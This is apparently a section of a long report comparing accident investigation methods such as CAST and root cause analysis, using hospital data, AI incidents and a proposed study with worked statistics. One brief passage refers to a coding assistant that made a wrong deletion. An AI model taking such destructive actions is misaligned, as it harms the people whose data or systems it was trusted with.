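|---|---|---|
| Reports | 300 | 214 |
| Recommendations | 1,006 | 760 |
| Average per report | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Strong | 6% | 2% |
| Medium | 51% | 15% |
| Weak | 43% | 82% |

(The Australian percentages are shares of 1,314 grades, because some recommendations received more than one. The Hong Kong figures cover only RCA, while the Australian investigators also used other methods.)

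Training and education made up 61% of the recommendations in Hong Kong. In one case, a patient got the wrong dose of an antibiotic partly because communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist was unclear. The report didn't explain what had been unclear, and the hospital responded by sharing the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting. Kwok and colleagues suggest that the investigators lacked training, since the hospital authority had last run a course in 2009.

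American reports follow the same pattern. Wiig and colleagues describe a review by Kellogg and colleagues (2017) of 302 RCAs, in which most of the solutions were training, changes to a process or reinforcement of a policy. A different method alone may not change this, since most of the English mental health trust's recommendations were still administrative after it dropped RCA.

These grades are predictions based on the type of action. Kwok and colleagues did not check whether hospitals carried out the recommendations or what happened afterwards. A measure graded strong would not prevent a recurrence if it addressed the wrong cause. Some measures graded weak may also be worthwhile. Double checks count as weak in the Hong Kong study, but a double check might have caught the missed server at Knight Capital.

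Some repairs to an AI system are hard to place on the scale. Retraining the coding assistant might rank as strong because it wouldn't depend on any engineer's memory, but it might only make the wrong deletion rarer, whereas narrower credentials would make it impossible. For learned models, the scale would need to reflect how much a repair relies on changes in the model's behavior, as well as in people's.

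### Whether incidents happen again

The most direct test of an investigation is whether similar incidents become rarer. Bowditch and colleagues write that little evidence links healthcare investigation methods to less harm to patients. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation* (2023), a review of research on hospitals' own investigations, reports that none of the 11 studies it covered provided comprehensive data on recurrence. One of those studies, by Kellogg and colleagues, found that similar incidents recurred despite multiple investigations.

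The most favorable figures come from another of the 11 studies, in which local managers rated the effect of 277 actions that their hospitals had carried out. They judged that 47.4% had made things much better, 37.0% had made things better, and none had made things worse. But people tend to rate their own projects generously, and the managers' opinions don't show whether fewer patients were injured.

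*Grading recommendations for enhanced patient safety in sentinel event analysis* (2024) reports that the frequency of incidents causing death or serious harm has barely changed in recent years. It also cites a survey in which most of the Dutch hospital executives responsible for patient safety said that such events recurred at their hospitals. These findings are discouraging, but they don't prove that the investigations failed, because harm might have risen without them and hospitals that take investigation seriously may report more of what goes wrong.

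Serious incidents are also too rare for most hospitals to learn much from a change in their number. The 43 Hong Kong hospitals together reported eight procedures on the wrong patient or body part in two years. If they adopted a new method of investigation and reported four in the next two years, the drop could still be due to chance. Even if the average remained eight, they would report four or fewer about one time in ten. A single hospital might need decades of data to tell whether the new method helped.

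Very little evidence links any method, including both CAST and RCA, to fewer repeat incidents. Researchers compared methods on the insulin overdose, the heart operations and the Norwegian boat, but they didn't follow the organisations afterwards to see which list of causes did more good.

### Long lists and short ones

In the Joint Research Centre notes, Leveson herself records the complaint that CAST produces long lists of recommendations. The complaint is reasonable, because a hospital that receives 50 recommendations may choose the ten easiest and report good progress, even if the one that mattered was among the other 40.

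She replies that too many investigations stop after finding a cause or two. They then fix the symptoms, and the underlying problems cause further losses. She also observes that a CAST report can disturb managers because it includes their own contributions to the accident. Some complaints about the length of a list may therefore be objections to particular causes on it.

The hospital studies partly support Leveson's reply. Investigators in Hong Kong wrote fewer than four recommendations per report and only one strong recommendation for every 12 reports, so their short lists can't be defended as the best of many measures considered. About a tenth of the Australian investigations proposed only weak measures. Neither result shows that CAST would have done better, and a longer list is worse if it only adds reminders.

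Much of this dispute goes away if investigators separate the causes they found from the actions they recommend. They can record 40 causes, choose five actions, and explain why they didn't address the remaining causes. Choosing the actions is still difficult. Bos, van der Laan and Dongelmans (2020), in *Prioritising recommendations following analyses of adverse events in healthcare*, looked for a validated, user-friendly way to rank recommendations. They found 11 methods, none of which met all their criteria.

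A fault tree could still help with part of the choice after a CAST investigation. If the hospital in the sepsis case could make only one change that month, its tree would give it a reason to restore the manual rounds rather than turn the paging back on, because the rounds block both routes to the harm.

The tree cannot rank causes that might lead to a different accident. Managers on the sepsis ward didn't know that paging was off. Telling them would not have protected the woman if the post had stayed empty, so somebody who wants to prevent an exact repeat would rank their ignorance low. Leveson would probably rank it near the top, because managers who don't know which safeguards are working are likely to make other bad decisions.

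A collection of incidents might show which of the listed causes is right, though a single incident can't. Bowditch and colleagues want hospitals to combine data across investigations. If managers were unaware of a disabled safeguard in four unrelated incidents, the hospital has good reason to spend money on telling them, even if that wouldn't have changed the outcome on the night the woman fell ill.

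## A study that could decide between the methods

To test whether one method finds more causes of AI failures than another, researchers would have to give two teams the same AI incident, access to people and records, and number of hours, so that only the method differed. None of the studies of CAST, AcciMap or RCA did this. Benner (2003), in *Investigating Investigation Methodologies*, thought that simultaneous investigations of one accident would probably be the most persuasive comparison, as long as the teams didn't interfere with each other.

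Benner tried an easier test first. He took a finished report on an accident that killed three workers at a plastics plant and entered its facts, a few at a time, into a different method called Multilinear Events Sequencing. This exposed gaps in the report. It didn't include, for example, whether the tank cover that blew off had hit any of the workers. But he had nobody to ask about the gaps, and his own firm published guides to the method he was testing.

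This section proposes a new study design. Parts of it come from the studies named below, but no published source describes the whole design.

### What to count

The main outcome should be the number of distinct causes that a team finds and independent judges confirm. Teams can lengthen a list by splitting its entries, so the researchers should set a rule for splitting and merging before anyone starts. One workable rule is to count two entries as one cause if the same people would fix both with the same repair. In the invented sepsis case, "the screen showed the woman in green" and "the nurse believed the woman was stable" would count as one cause. The stalled laboratory feed and the program's treatment of missing values would count as two, even if a team put them in one sentence.

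The choice of rule for merging causes can favor one school. If the researchers merged every cause with whatever it led to, they would count the board's wish to save money, the end of the manual rounds, and any other management decision in between as a single cause. CAST would then get little credit for finding those decisions.

Judges should confirm an entry only if the evidence shows that the condition existed and that the harm would have been clearly less likely, or less severe, without it. They shouldn't know which method produced the entry. An editor would have to rewrite all the entries in plain words, because a phrase such as "process model" would reveal the method, and then shuffle them. Afterwards the judges could guess the method behind each entry. If they guessed right much more than half the time, the editing would have failed to hide the methods.

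The proposed study needs more than one judge. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, had language models investigate 12 past software faults in driverless mining trucks. Two engineers, who knew how the company had repaired each fault, then rated three explanations of each on the same written scale. One accepted an explanation in nine cases and the other in four. The stricter engineer accepted nothing that the other rejected, so much of the gap came from how strict each was. In the proposed study, at least three judges should first practise on shared examples, and each should rate both teams' entries so that a judge's strictness affects both methods.

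Judges should assess the causes, not the diagrams. *Solving problems*, an experiment with three root cause analysis tools, found that groups using two of the tools usually drew the diagram accurately but struggled to find specific and reasonable root causes.

### What to hold equal

The researchers should form teams with the same mix of skills, for example a nurse, a machine learning engineer and a safety specialist, and then assign each team a method at random. If people chose for themselves, those who already liked to ask about management would probably choose CAST.

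One group of teams would use CAST. A second would use a chain-of-events method done well, with a timeline, a fault tree and a search for latent errors. If the second group used a weak version, such as the five whys alone, a better result for CAST would be almost no evidence in its favor. Both groups should get the same number of training hours, and experienced users of each method should approve the training in advance so that they can't later blame it for a poor result. A third group could investigate with no named method at all. If it did just as well as the others, there would be little evidence that either method helps.

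Each method needs several teams, because if a single CAST team beats a single RCA team, it may simply have had better investigators. Johnson, Oltedal and Holloway studied how individuals differ when they independently apply one technique to the same accident, in *Comparing the identification of recommendations by different accident investigators*.

The CAST team could also have a head start at companies that have already used STPA, the related method for finding hazards in advance. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), a CAST investigation could start quickly in that case because it can reuse the existing control structure diagram. The researchers should give that diagram to both teams or to neither.

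Because CAST's main strength may be the questions it raises, equal access should mean that both teams can request any document and question any witness, not just that they receive the same fixed set of documents. The researchers should record what each team asks for.

A nurse who has already told her story to one team may tell it differently to the next. To avoid this, one interviewer could ask her both teams' questions in a single session and give each team only the answers to its own questions. A second interview would allow follow-up questions.

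### Planting the causes

In one version of the study, the researchers would build working imitations of a hospital ward, a bank and a software company, each running a real learned model, and plant 20 causes of harm in each. At the bank, they might change a data supplier's codes, pay loan officers for each file they process, and send complaints to a mailbox that nobody reads. Actors would play the staff from scripts stating what each person knew. The researchers would also plant decoys, such as a server restart that happened just before the harm but did not contribute to it.

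Because the researchers know the answers, they can count misses and false alarms. Recall is another name for the hit rate, here the share of the planted causes that a team finds. Precision is the share of a team's list that is right. Suppose two teams investigate the same imitation bank:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Causes listed | 10 | 30 |
| Right | 9 | 15 |
| False alarms | 1 | 15 |
| Planted causes missed | 11 | 5 |
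| Recall | 9 / 20 = 45% | 15 / 20 = 75% |
| Precision | 9 / 10 = 90% | 15 / 30 = 50% |

Team B found more of the causes, but half of its list was wrong. The Matthews correlation coefficient can't settle which team did better, because it needs a count of correct rejections, and teams that write their own lists have no fixed set of options to reject. The F1 score, which *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* mentions as an alternative, does without them. With *H* for hits, *FA* for false alarms and *M* for misses, it is

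F1 = 2*H* / (2*H* + *FA* + *M*).

Team A scores 18 / (18 + 1 + 11) = 0.60 and Team B scores 30 / (30 + 15 + 5) = 0.60. A tie between two such different lists is a good reason to publish recall and precision separately.

A team might also find a fault that nobody planted. The researchers could remove it and run the imitation bank again. If that made the harm clearly less likely, they should add the fault to the answer key used to score every team.

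The main weakness of this version is that whoever plants the causes may favor one theory. Supporters of CAST would tend to plant missing feedback and false beliefs, which CAST users are instructed to look for. Supporters of event chains would tend to plant faults that leave a trace in the logs. Each side could plant 10 of the 20 causes without seeing the other's, and the researchers could report recall for each half. The most informative result would be each team's recall on the causes planted by the other side.

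Splitting the planting doesn't solve a deeper problem with organisational causes. The researchers can check that a faulty data feed matters by repairing it and running the software again. But loan officers' pay matters in the imitation bank only because the script has the actors approve files with little scrutiny when they are paid in a certain way. If real loan officers don't behave as scripted, a team could get full marks for finding a cause that matters much less in real banks.

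An imitation workplace allows one test that would be very hard to run in a real hospital. Each team could choose three repairs. The researchers could then make those repairs and run the workplace another 1,000 times with different patients, applicants or requests. The number of harmful runs would show whether a longer list of causes led to better repairs. Limiting each team to three repairs would also address the complaint that CAST produces too many recommendations to choose from.

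### Pairing teams on real incidents

The other version uses real incidents. When a hospital, bank or software company has one, a CAST team and a chain-of-events team investigate it at the same time without seeing each other's notes. The organisation's pressures and habits are real rather than invented for the study. But no full list of the causes exists, so judges can confirm what the teams found but can't tell how much both teams missed.

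Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and then make a second catch. If marked fish make up a large share of the second catch, the lake probably holds few others. This method is called capture-recapture, and the two teams' lists can serve as the two catches.

Suppose judges confirm 8 causes from the chain-of-events team and 14 from the CAST team, and 6 causes are on both lists. The chain-of-events team found 6 of the CAST team's 14, or 43%. If it found the same share of all the causes, its 8 causes are 43% of the total, which makes the total about 19. Chapman's version of the estimate corrects a bias that appears when the numbers are small. With *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the two teams' causes and *m* for those they share, it is

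(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1 = (9 × 15) / 7 − 1 ≈ 18.3.

The teams found 16 distinct causes between them and, by this estimate, missed about two. Recall was therefore about 44% for the chain-of-events team and 77% for the CAST team. The estimate is rough even if its assumptions hold, since an approximate 95% interval extends to about 23 causes in total.

Those assumptions probably don't hold. The formula works only if a cause that one team finds is no more likely than any other to be on the other team's list, but some causes are easy and both teams will find them. Suppose the incident really had 30 causes, six that anybody would notice and 24 that were hard to find. The chain-of-events team finds the easy six and two hard ones, and the CAST team finds the easy six and eight hard ones. By chance they would share about 0.7 of the hard causes on average (2 × 8 / 24). The researchers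 could easily end up with the same counts of 8, 14 and 6, and the formula would give 18 when there were 30.

Differences between the methods can instead make the estimate too high. If the chain-of-events team spent most of its time in the logs while the CAST team was questioning managers, their lists would overlap less than expected by chance. With three shared causes instead of six, the same formula gives about 33. The researchers should therefore treat the total as a rough guide to how many causes everyone missed. They can compare the teams without it, since one found 14 confirmed causes and the other found 8.

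Using real incidents also introduces selection bias. A company that lets two outside teams question its managers is probably more open than most, and CAST may do better there than elsewhere.

### How many incidents

The researchers would subtract one team's confirmed causes from the other's for each incident and average the differences. How many incidents they need depends on the size of the average difference and on how much it varies. Suppose CAST finds three more causes on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of five. For an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of incidents is about

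(1.96 + 0.84)² × (5 / 3)² ≈ 21.8,

or 22. A calculation that allows for estimating the standard deviation from the same data adds about two more.

These figures are plausible. Lehtinen, Mäntylä and colleagues (2015), in *Diagrams or structural lists in software project retrospectives*, tested 11 teams of software students in Finland. Each team analysed its own project's problems twice, once by drawing a diagram of the causes and once by writing a bulleted list, in random order and with the same time limits. After the researchers removed duplicates, the diagram sessions averaged 107 causes and the list sessions 94. From the teams' individual counts, the standard deviation of the difference is about 21, so the average difference was 0.62 standard deviations, close to the 0.6 in the example.

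Nine of the 11 teams found more causes with the diagram, but the overall result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065). By the formula above, detecting an effect of that size would have required about 21 teams. The results of an earlier controlled experiment by Bjørnson, Wang and Arisholm (2008), *Improving the effectiveness of root cause analysis in post mortem analysis*, also favored a freely drawn network of causes over a fishbone diagram. So the way a team draws causes can affect how many it finds. But Lehtinen and colleagues caution that the number of causes doesn't show whether they are correct or relevant, and neither experiment compared event tracing with a systems method.

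The total of 22 incidents depends on guesses, including a standard deviation of five. If the standard deviation were ten, the study would need 88 incidents. Even at five, separate answers for hospitals, banks and software companies would require about 22 incidents in each field, or 66 altogether. Some teams will drop out, and a pair can't be used if either team does. Allford and Wood report that six in every 11 teams completed the Joint Research Centre exercise. If pairs finished at that rate, the researchers would have to start with about 40 incidents to end up with 22.

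The study would take a lot of skilled work. If two teams of three people analyzed each of the 22 incidents, and each person spent 40 hours per incident, the analyses would take 5,280 hours, not counting the time to judge the results.

### Language models as analysts

Language models could carry out many of these analyses for very little money. Mylius proposed using them to draft fault trees from incident reports. Researchers could also have a model investigate the same incident with different methods, starting a new session each time so that nothing carries over, whereas human analysts can't forget what they learned from the first method. *Advanced Assistance for Traffic Crash Analysis* (2025) cites a system that searched 500 crash narratives for overlooked factors in seven minutes, with 96% accuracy, while human experts needed 25 hours on average. The paper also lists invented facts and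 causal links that nobody observed as risks.

Early attempts to automate the analysis with AI needed a lot of human help. In *Air Accident Analysis with AI*, Fowler, de Oliveira and Cardoso Júnior (2025) asked ChatGPT 3.5 to analyze a 1990 British Airways accident with CAST and then AcciMap. ChatGPT listed 13 safety constraints that the researchers accepted unchanged. But it covered only the maintenance technicians and their procedures until the researchers asked about the airline's quality control and the aviation authority. It later produced a control structure that wrongly put air traffic control under the crew's command. It also got a part number wrong, and its AcciMap diagrams remained superficial after corrections.

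The model was already old by then, and newer ones may well do better. A better model wouldn't fix the experiment's two other flaws. The accident was so well documented that ChatGPT's training data may have included the official explanation. ChatGPT also produced the AcciMap and the CAST analysis in the same conversation, and Fowler and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier work may have helped with the later.

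Seegers and colleagues avoided much of this in their test on the mining trucks. They gave the models each truck's recording and the software as it stood just before the repair, and withheld everything written later. Separate agents, all running Claude Sonnet 5, worked on each incident in parallel. One used fault trees, another used the five whys and related techniques, and others examined the code. The system then merged and ranked their explanations. One of its top three explanations pointed to a faulty file in 10 of the 12 cases, compared with 8 for a single agent with the same tools. The typical cost per incident was $8.69 for the multi-agent system and $0.94 for the single agent.

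In three cases the system named a file or module that engineers later changed, but neither expert accepted any of its explanations of the fault. The timelines were more dependable. In eight cases both experts said the timeline at least narrowed the search to the right area, and neither found any of the 12 timelines misleading. These results count in favor of event chains, though nobody asked the agents to try CAST.

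The test also shows how a scoring rule can decide a comparison in advance. The experts compared each explanation with the change engineers had made to the code. An explanation that named a real contributing factor but not the defect could score at most 3 out of 5, and the researchers required a 4, so an agent that discovered only that managers had cancelled a safety test would have failed. A CAST agent would probably have done badly under this rule even if everything it wrote was true.

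At $8.69 a run, five runs with each of two methods on 22 incidents would cost about $1,900. But five runs of one model may all overlook the same thing, so they can't be treated as five independent investigators. Ranking explanations by agreement between agents can also put the correct one below wrong ones. In one of the truck cases, a truck sometimes drove onto the edge of a ramp because a brief burst of speed had switched off its search for dangerous terrain. Only one agent worked this out, and its explanation came third because the ranking gave more weight to explanations that several agents shared.

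Extra runs on the same incident also can't replace extra incidents, because they show how consistently the model uses each method on that incident, not whether the result would hold at another hospital. The proposed study could use language models for a cheap first round, to test the merging rule and estimate how much the counts vary. The models could also be a permanent third set of analysts alongside the human teams. A finding that CAST helped the models but not the people would matter to a hospital that planned to let a model do the analysis.

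Using models as judges is riskier. Seegers and colleagues had two models rate the same explanations as the experts. One of them, which had also written the explanations, accepted an explanation in exactly the same nine cases as the more lenient expert, but gave the same score as that expert to only 28% of the individual explanations.

### What the results would mean

The case for CAST would be strong if its teams found more confirmed causes than the other teams in the same number of hours, without a much larger share of wrong entries. They would also have to find more of the causes planted by supporters of event chains, and to find more causes in the real incidents as well as the imitation ones. The case would be stronger still if the CAST teams' three repairs prevented more harm.

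Supporters of event-chain analysis would have a good case if their teams found about as many causes with fewer false alarms, or found them sooner. The researchers should record when each team finds each cause, because CAST starts slowly. If the event-chain teams had found more causes after ten hours but fewer after forty, the better method would depend on how much time an organisation has for the analysis.

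A study that found no difference would be harder to interpret. With 22 incidents and a standard deviation of five, an observed average difference of zero would still be consistent with a true average difference of about two causes in either direction. The researchers should state in advance the largest difference they would consider too small to matter, and they would need more incidents to show that the true difference was smaller than that.

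To find out whether access matters more than method, the researchers could vary both. Half of the teams using each method would get only the logs, and the other half could also question staff and read management records. The average number of confirmed causes might then look like this:

| | Logs only | Logs, interviews and management records |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of events | 6 | 12 |
| CAST | 7 | 13 |

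In this hypothetical result, investigators find six more causes with better access and one more with CAST. An organisation would gain far more by opening its records to investigators than by retraining them to use CAST. A regulator would do better to require companies to keep logs and make managers available to investigators than to prescribe a method.

The methods might also differ in how much they gain from access. Suppose CAST teams with full access found 17 causes instead of 13, while the other three figures stayed the same. CAST teams would then find one more cause than teams using the other method when both had only logs, and five more when both could question managers. That would give a hospital that can interview its own managers a good reason to learn CAST, but a customer with only its own logs would have little reason to do so.
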